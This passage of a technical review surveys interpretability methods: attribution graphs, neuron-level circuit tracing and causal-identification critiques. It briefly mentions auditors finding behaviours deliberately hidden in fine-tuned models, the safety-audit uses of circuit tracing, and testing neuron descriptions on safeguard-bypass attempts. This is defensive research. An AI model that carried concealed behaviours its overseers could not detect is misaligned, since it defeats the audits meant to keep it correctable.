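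Lindsey and colleagues ran a stronger test on academic citations, where the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also fires. One example cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year of publication is its number plus 1959, and Haiku predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction became 1998. They could work out the new final digit from the inserted feature's label, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its effect through later features was enough to change the prediction.

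When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its explanation described a different method, which was to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph for the longer prompt containing this question had the same addition features as before.

The division into paths also agrees with earlier work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who examined neurons and described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". But other researchers have found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations that resemble trigonometry. In the comparison of replications by researchers from five organisations, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen point out that attribution graphs do not seem to recover this structure, and report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in the original network's representations. The addition-table features may therefore be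 pieces of a smoother mechanism, even though interventions on them work.

### Exchanging the middle step

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also has direct positive connections to "Austin".

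The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring any intervention's effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When the team suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave completions that were not capitals.

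The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, "Texas", with "California". They identified a group of "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar replacements worked with places that are not US states, though some required stronger activation.

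This is better evidence than a correlation. The "Texas" features and the answer "Austin" could occur together because "Dallas" triggers each independently, like the two features that both respond to "http". In that case, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features would leave the answer unchanged, because the prompt still contains "Dallas".

Suppressing the Texas features without replacing them would also test this, but less sharply, because a large disturbance can make a network lose the right answer for many reasons. Haiku could have given thousands of wrong answers, and it gave the one the two-step account predicts, Sacramento. The exchange also suggests that the next step is general, so whatever turns "Texas" into "Austin" can also turn "California" into "Sacramento". The California features may still promote "Sacramento" by simple association, without using the word "capital",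 but this is less likely because Haiku stopped naming capitals when the "say a capital" group was suppressed. None of this rules out the memorised shortcut, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it operates alongside the two-step path.

The researchers also replaced parts of Haiku's computation as it completed prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym of "small" in each prompt's language. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, again from English, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. A third replacement changed only the language of the answer. If Haiku had memorised each answer separately, it would be hard to explain why these three parts can change independently. However, the synonym replacement worked only when the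 synonym features were about four times as active as they were on the prompt they came from.

### Replications on other models

Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas result on Gemma 2 2B using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original activity.

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
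|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | Not in the top five | 0.112 |

Some of the added activity may have promoted California in general rather than its capital, because "San" begins the names of several Californian cities. Two of the study's four researchers worked at Anthropic and the other two were in its fellowship programme, so the replication is not fully independent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports a "Texas" circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, found by tracing neurons instead of transcoder features.

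Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer must be greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire tested whether a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features leads to the same explanation.

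Goodfire drew a graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the features with the strongest connections to the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature promotes each possible answer. Many features were clearly relevant, including some that fire just before the larger numbers in a text. One of these responded to a later date in Roman numerals. Finding the relevant features took much less work than the 2023 experiments.

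But Goodfire's findings were less tidy than the earlier account. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Other features are extremely narrow, including one that contributes only when the starting year is 11. Some features have no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One promotes even numbers after odd ones and also fires in phrases such as "pros and cons". Another, among the 15 most influential of 137, promotes small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task.

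Goodfire suggests two possible reasons for the differences. Its calculation considers each feature in isolation, although features interact in the full model, and it selected the features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many. The transcoder may also divide the computation differently from the network. Goodfire did not change any features to see what would happen, so by the standard of Ameisen and colleagues, its graph remains a hypothesis, although it partly agrees with an independent account.

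A more surprising finding is that Haiku seems to choose a rhyme before writing the line, though attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there made Haiku write a line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made Haiku end the line with that word in 70% of cases.

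*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a simpler form of planning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features are already active before it makes this choice. Suppressing such features made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five corrected many failures, while doing the same to random features did not help. The effects became much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so the path depends on intermediate steps such as "say an". In rhyming couplets, the study found that even the larger models seldom plan far ahead.

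*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested the poetry result on small open models. Interventions produced a curve with the same shape as in Haiku, but no probe recovered the planned-word features at the line break. The study concludes that "getting the curve is not the same as getting the circuit". This does not refute the finding about Haiku, because larger models may plan in ways that smaller ones do not.

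### What the researchers claim

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published cases come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The team calls them "existence proofs", meaning evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts. A low success rate matters less for this kind of claim. The Dallas experiments can show that Haiku identifies Texas on that prompt even if most other graphs are unreadable, but they cannot show how often the model reasons in two steps.

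Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to choose their cases before running interventions on them. Selection would be a more serious problem if they had run interventions on many prompts and published only those that worked. They did not preregister their hypotheses. They believe the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

They also limit their claims about the original network, writing that they cannot use the graphs to "draw conclusions with certainty about the underlying model". Successful interventions do give them confidence in "real (though potentially incomplete) mechanisms". Ameisen and colleagues similarly say their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level", because most of their experiments change whole groups of features and check the direction of the effect, and their broader tests found that predictions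 were much worse many layers downstream.

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but do not directly show a general algorithm for adding any two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues think the method might sometimes catch a hidden problem in a safety audit, but is very likely to miss important computations. They say that finding nothing wrong would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

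## The case for tracing the network's own neurons

Even when an intervention confirms a transcoder graph's prediction, the mechanism can remain in doubt, because the graph's features belong to a second model that may reach the same outputs by different steps. Tracing the network's own neurons removes this particular doubt, because they do the original network's computing. A graph of neurons also doesn't require training a transcoder, and it needs no error nodes because the neurons together produce an MLP's entire output.

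Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The case for going back to neurons depends on whether a small number of them account for a given behaviour and whether people can tell what those neurons do.

### Attribution through neurons

Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University. They argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features measured neurons in the wrong place. Earlier work treated the numbers in an MLP's output as its neurons, but each of those numbers is a sum of contributions from all the neurons.

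The individual numbers in an MLP's output have no meaning of their own, because one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get different numbers without changing the network's behavior. The activity inside the MLP can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Tracing this activity instead of the MLP's output made the team's circuits about 100 times smaller.

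The team also changed the method of attribution. The usual one, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. It gives noisy results on deep networks, and in this study it took ten backward passes. RelP takes one. Like circuit tracing, it freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators on each prompt. It then scores a neuron $v$ by how much its activity differs between a sentence $x$ and an altered version $x'$, multiplied by a gradient:

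$$\mathrm{score}(v) = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the difference between the logits of two possible next words.

RelP must also deal with the nonlinearity inside each neuron. In the Llama model that the team studied, a neuron has two inputs, a gate $g$ and a second input $u$, and its activity is

$$v = g\,\sigma(g)\,u$$

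where $\sigma$ rises from zero to one. RelP treats $\sigma(g)$ as a constant and gives each of the two inputs half the credit for their product. Suppose $g$ is 2 and comes entirely from neuron A, while $u$ is 3 and comes entirely from neuron B. Since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, the activity is 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28, and A and B get 2.64 each. The credits add up correctly, but removing either A or B would reduce the activity by the full 5.28, to zero.

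So an edge between two neurons also describes a simplified model, even though the neurons themselves are real. The edge measures a share of credit, calculated with parts of the computation held fixed. Like an edge in a transcoder graph, it needs testing on the original network.

### A few hundred neurons for a verb

The team's main test was subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In harder sentences, a second noun with a different number comes between the subject and the verb. The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and used 40 other pairs for testing. They left the top-ranked neurons alone and fixed all the others at their average activity. Their faithfulness score measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives:

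$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

If the right verb's logit exceeds the wrong verb's by 4 in the full model, by 3.6 in the circuit, and by 0 when every neuron is set to its average value, the circuit scores 0.9. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, to see whether the difference disappeared.

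About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of autoencoder features had to be at least as large to reach the same quality. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

However, the comparison was with autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues did compare their transcoders with neurons, but selected the neurons by an activity threshold instead of tracing them with gradients. It remains unclear how much a cross-layer transcoder improves on well-chosen neurons.

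The Transluce team also repeated the Dallas experiment, in which Haiku appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They wrote 50 questions of this kind for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

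They then scaled each group's activity up or down. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. With the "Texas" neurons suppressed, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Scaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

Changing the activity of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on a majority of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is strong evidence that the neuron takes part in getting from a state to its capital, and the experiment didn't use a transcoder.

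However, the agreement with Haiku is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers knew the six groups beforehand and chose about one neuron in eleven by reading descriptions, so some of the match may come from the selection. The labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un".

### Rereading the cat and car neurons

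*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that neurons are readable after all. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company that rebuilt circuit tracing on GPT-2, and was one of the researchers who described the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1 in 2020. Cammarata now argues that those researchers misread their two best-known examples.

One example was the neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other was the car detector whose signal seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons in the next layer. If the network had stored the car signal there to save space, some later neuron should recover it from that particular combination of dog neurons. According to Cammarata, none does, and nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

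*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new interpretations. The cat and car neuron detects V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face or the spray from a fireboat, and round shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. The "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, which include many dogs and some cars. The whiskers and fur in the 2020 images came from the method used to generate them, which searches for the image that most activates a neuron. This search tends to drift towards animals because the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs.

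Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but in the improved version 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This suggests that InceptionV1's neurons were hard to interpret largely because of a defect in that network, and not because networks in general have too few neurons.

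高 reports another experiment, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader but coherent category. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a shortage of neurons forced a network to combine unrelated concepts, these ten should have been hard to interpret.

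The result fits poorly with superposition, but the theory predicts overlap mainly for rare concepts, and curves appear in almost every photograph, so this layer may have been a poor place to look. A stronger test would compress a layer that has to represent thousands of rare things, such as the names of people and towns.

A neuron in a language model adds its vector to the residual stream when its activity is positive and subtracts it when its activity is negative. In the essay, Cammarata calls each sign a pole and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

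The 90% figure depends on how one counts. A neuron that promoted one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would count as two successes. The figure also depends on which activations one ignores as too weak. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges these choices, calling the number a rough guide and the essay a working hypothesis.

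The essay explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which the range of inputs a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated.

This explanation needs independent checks, because a series of reasonable steps can connect almost any two things. In 高's illustration, a neuron that fires for yellow rapeseed flowers starts to fire for the animals in flower fields too, and eventually for broccoli. Tracking a neuron during training can show that these steps occurred, but it doesn't make the final set easy to describe. A description that covers flowers, animals and broccoli is useful only if it lets people predict what else will make the neuron fire.

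### Testing descriptions by prediction

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tried this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. One shared expert runs on every token.

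The team first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For every token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activity in roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range of values.

They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons drove them and how later neurons used the output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare "Tornado" mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

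Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model then received only the description and had to use it in three ways:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate its strong activity token by token | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text that makes it fire | Stronger activity than anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

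The first task is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado looks different from a random one. The simulation is harder because it requires the right activity on the right tokens, and the score depends on whether the simulated values restore the network's predictions. Few labels in transcoder graphs have had a comparable test. But the simulation covers only strong activity, where neurons are easiest to describe.

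### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one clear effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a password-cracking tool and for one of the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

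Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which translates a vector from the middle of the network into the concepts it represents. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron is therefore typical in that it adds one recognisable concept, even when its inputs are varied.

The figure's accuracy depends on the lens. A J-lens averages Jacobians (tables of how a small change at one point alters the values at another) over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. They built an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. A noisy lens might miss a second concept or show one that has no effect.

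Shone and Dunlap also moved a neuron's output to other layers to test whether it means the same thing at different depths. The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters because an edge in a circuit graph can span many layers. If the meaning of a vector changed along the way, a reader who knew what the first neuron writes would still not know what the second one receives.

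Facts were spread across neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. This was one reason researchers had given up on tracing them. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a graph of a single fact would have many nodes that were generally readable.

Shone and Dunlap's second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compared neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

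Neurons also make it easier to compare versions of a model. Fine-tuning, a round of further training, leaves the same neurons in place, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each one before and after. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models. A transcoder trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned one badly, and training a new transcoder takes more compute and produces different features.

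### The count rises with size

If large models used only a handful of neurons at a time, tracing them would get easier relative to the size of the model. Soon after the Goodfire paper appeared, a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether they do in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep for each token if loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%.

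In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number that the model needed still rose steeply:

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
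| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Goodfire tested also needs a larger share of its neurons than the paper's headline figure of 320 out of 4,096, or 7.8%. That figure excludes the shared expert, which Goodfire left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, it found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the requirement to 12%.

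The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only a few kinds of token, that expert's neurons will activate most strongly on those kinds, whatever the neurons compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model. The problem may not apply there, because that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

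None of this shows that individual neurons are unreadable. The group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim. Cammarata also reports that in larger versions of InceptionV1, several neurons for particular kinds of car replaced a single neuron for cars. A similar change in language models could explain the rising count. A larger model would need more neurons for the same text because each does a narrower job, and each might even be easier to describe.

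The counts also include the neurons a model needs for every part of predicting ordinary text, such as grammar, topic and style, while the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement are for one choice between two verbs. A model that uses 286,000 neurons per token can still have a small circuit for one behaviour. The replication is stronger evidence against being able to understand everything a large model does on a token, since even with a perfect description of each neuron, a person would have hundreds of thousands of descriptions to read.

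The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and points out that interpretability research began partly as a way to anticipate unexpected behaviour. The post suggests testing descriptions on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

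Goodfire's writing task partly answers this. Texts written from the descriptions excited neurons more than anything in the corpus, which shows that a description identifies something that strongly excites the neuron. But these texts cannot reveal an unrelated trigger that the description leaves out. Finding such triggers would require unusual inputs chosen without looking at the description.

### From readable neurons to readable connections

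The evidence for using neurons is weaker for the connections in a circuit than for its units. In the agreement experiments, the Transluce team also ranked edges. They started with the top 1,000 neurons, which allow up to about 500,000 pairs, and removed the lowest-ranked edges. The circuit needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, an average of 100 outgoing edges per neuron, even though the task was only to choose between two forms of a verb.

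A person could understand all 1,000 neurons and still be unable to follow how they produce the verb. Neurons with single meanings make each edge easier to interpret but don't reduce the number of edges.

The result also depends on the method used to define the edges. RelP can measure a neuron's total effect on a later neuron, including effects through other neurons, or only its direct effect. Direct effects gave more faithful circuits than total effects or Integrated Gradients. The figure of 100,000 comes from the best of these three methods, and a better method might need fewer.

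*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* acknowledges that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The same researchers later built ADAG to group and describe nodes automatically. Tigges and colleagues instead describe a neuron by the connections it uses in each mode. Others train networks with few non-zero weights, so there are fewer connections to begin with.

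Grouping neurons makes a neuron graph readable, much as supernodes do for a transcoder graph. Each neuron in the Dallas diagram is part of Llama itself, but the researchers chose the groups and their labels.

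## The case that a graph alone does not identify a cause

Tracing neurons removes the doubt about a substitute model, but with either kind of graph, a different circuit, with other units or steps, might fit the same measurements equally well. Researchers who raise this objection borrow the idea of identification from statistics and economics. Data identify the answer to a causal question when, together with the stated assumptions, they leave only one answer. If several remain, a reader can't tell from the graph whether the one it shows is right.

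### Two circuits with the same answers

Psychologists test abstract thinking with a puzzle about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare two small circuits that solve a puzzle of this form. The stepwise circuit checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. The direct circuit also checks the left pair but never uses the result, because it works out the answer from all four shapes in one step. Here is how they handle a triangle and a triangle on the left, with a square and a circle on the right:

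| | Stepwise circuit | Direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Left-pair unit | Match | Match |
| Answer | No | No |
| Answer after setting the left-pair unit to "no match" | Yes | No |

The two circuits give the same answer to every puzzle, and the left-pair unit has the same values in both, so neither their outputs nor recordings of that unit can distinguish them. An arrow from the unit to the answer would be correct only for the stepwise circuit. Changing the unit's value can tell the circuits apart, because it affects the answer only in the stepwise one.

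*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) applies this reasoning to cross-layer transcoders. If matching the original network's outputs is enough to make a transcoder faithful, any mechanism with those outputs counts as faithful, even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the network. Šekrst and Geld compare the transcoder to a model organism in biology, which supports conclusions about another species only to the extent that the two are alike.

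This argument is strongest against comparisons of final answers. Transcoder training is stricter, because the features have to reproduce the output of every MLP layer. But their steps could still differ from the model's, within a layer and across layers.

Šekrst and Geld regard the Dallas experiment as the best available kind of check, because the effect appeared in Haiku's own output. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, "Sacramento" would probably not have appeared. They think this reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the features still belong to the transcoder.

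### What each kind of claim requires

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks by Pearl's three levels of causal questions, which they call the rungs of a ladder. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Claim | Rung | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in this layer predicts refusal | Association | Recordings from prompts that the model refused or answered |
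| Changing this activity changes how often the model refuses | Intervention | The change itself, made on a set of prompts |
| The model would have refused this particular request if the activity had been different | Counterfactual | The same prompt with the change, and a statement of what else stays fixed |

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. Ablation, which means removing units, belongs on the middle rung. It shows the average effect of the removal on behaviour across the tested prompts. Other units may also be able to produce the behaviour, and the result may not hold for other prompts. Similarly, suppose a researcher copies activity from a refused prompt into an answered one, and the model now refuses. The copied activity is enough to cause a refusal, but the model may also be able to refuse without it.

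An attribution graph explains a single answer, so "Haiku answered Austin because the Texas features were active" is a counterfactual claim. The claim is justified in the local replacement model, where anyone can calculate what would happen without those features. But until someone intervenes on Haiku itself, the main evidence connecting the graph to Haiku is that the transcoder fits recordings of Haiku's activity, which is evidence of association.

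A researcher can run the same prompt through a neural network again with one thing changed, so Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are exceptionally difficult to verify seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A doctor, by contrast, cannot both give and withhold an aspirin for the same headache. Deciding what to change is harder. "Without the Texas features" could mean setting them to zero or to their average, with attention patterns frozen or free to adjust. These are different counterfactuals and may give different answers.

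In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, researchers would change some units, see an effect and report that they had found "the" circuit. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may just be a habit of the field. Joshi and colleagues blame an unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

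### An audit of stated assumptions

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether researchers state the assumptions their causal claims need. They examined ten papers, including the one in which Dunefsky and colleagues introduced their transcoder circuits. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state any.

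Many of the papers offered validation scores instead. A faithfulness score, for example, measures what happened in an experiment, but concluding from it that the circuit is the cause requires further assumptions. Five papers treated such a score as causal support without stating those assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two criticized such methods.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues changed a network's activity along a direction that seemed to represent a known feature, and the network's behaviour changed as expected. But activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the first result could not show that the network normally uses the first direction. That conclusion requires assuming that the intervention does not activate an otherwise dormant path.

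Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Neither found a dedicated section on assumptions in any paper. Depending on the rule for settling disagreements, 19 or 26 papers used validation scores in place of assumptions. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

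The authors acknowledge that they did not pick the papers at random, that one person coded the first ten, and that the coders of the 30 saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They therefore don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field. Relying on abstracts is a more serious weakness than they allow. An abstract rarely reveals whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the count of zero out of 30 is weak evidence. They did search the main text of the first ten papers, but researchers can state their assumptions without a separate section. Ameisen and colleagues, whose paper was not among the ten, did this when they warned about their substitute model.

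Lin and Liu ask authors who make causal claims to name the basis for them, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. For the Dallas graph, two assumptions would be that the features correspond to something Haiku uses, and that activating the California features did not open a path that is normally inactive in Haiku. Economists follow a similar convention. It has not ended their disputes, but critics know which assumption to challenge. Lin and Liu accept that such lists could become boilerplate.

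### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly summarises a more complicated system. Its main experimental tool is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define in *Causal Abstraction*. A researcher runs a network on one input, the base, while setting some of its units to the values they would have on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

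In the shape puzzle, suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no". Suppose the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, so its left pair does not match. The researcher runs the network on the base but sets the neurons that supposedly check the left pair to the values they take on the source. In the stepwise algorithm, neither pair matches after the same swap, so the answer becomes "yes". The network passes this test if its answer also changes to "yes".

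Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for each intermediate step. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand and confirmed by computer that it matched the algorithm on every pair, and also when they swapped both steps at once. On these inputs, each group of neurons therefore plays the same causal role as the corresponding step in the algorithm.

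The swap of "California" for "Texas" features in Haiku was a looser version of this test, because Lindsey and colleagues tried only a few such swaps and had to adjust the strength of some. Researchers cannot run every possible swap on a language model, so the accuracy is always an estimate from a sample.

Perfect accuracy shows that an algorithm fits. Another algorithm may fit as well, or the same one may fit a different set of neurons.

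### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check a huge number of possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, then answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is on, then answers 1 if either is true. The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they are different accounts of how a network gets its answer.

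The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "at least one input is on" if activity above 0.5 counts as "true", and "both inputs are on" if the cut-off is 1.5.

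They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched them under interchange interventions. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place one or the other in the network.

The counts rose steeply when the researchers trained networks of other sizes on simple logical functions:

| Median number of explanations | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
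|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation did not leave a single winner either.

The circuit counts are somewhat too high as a measure of variety, because adding a useless neuron to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. This objection does not apply to the two algorithms that both passed every swap.

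It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, which might rule out many alternative explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

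### Fitting any algorithm to a network

The searches in these small networks matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Larger networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers usually apply a reversible map that gives a layer's activity new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and then convert the activity back. Most studies use a linear map, such as a rotation.

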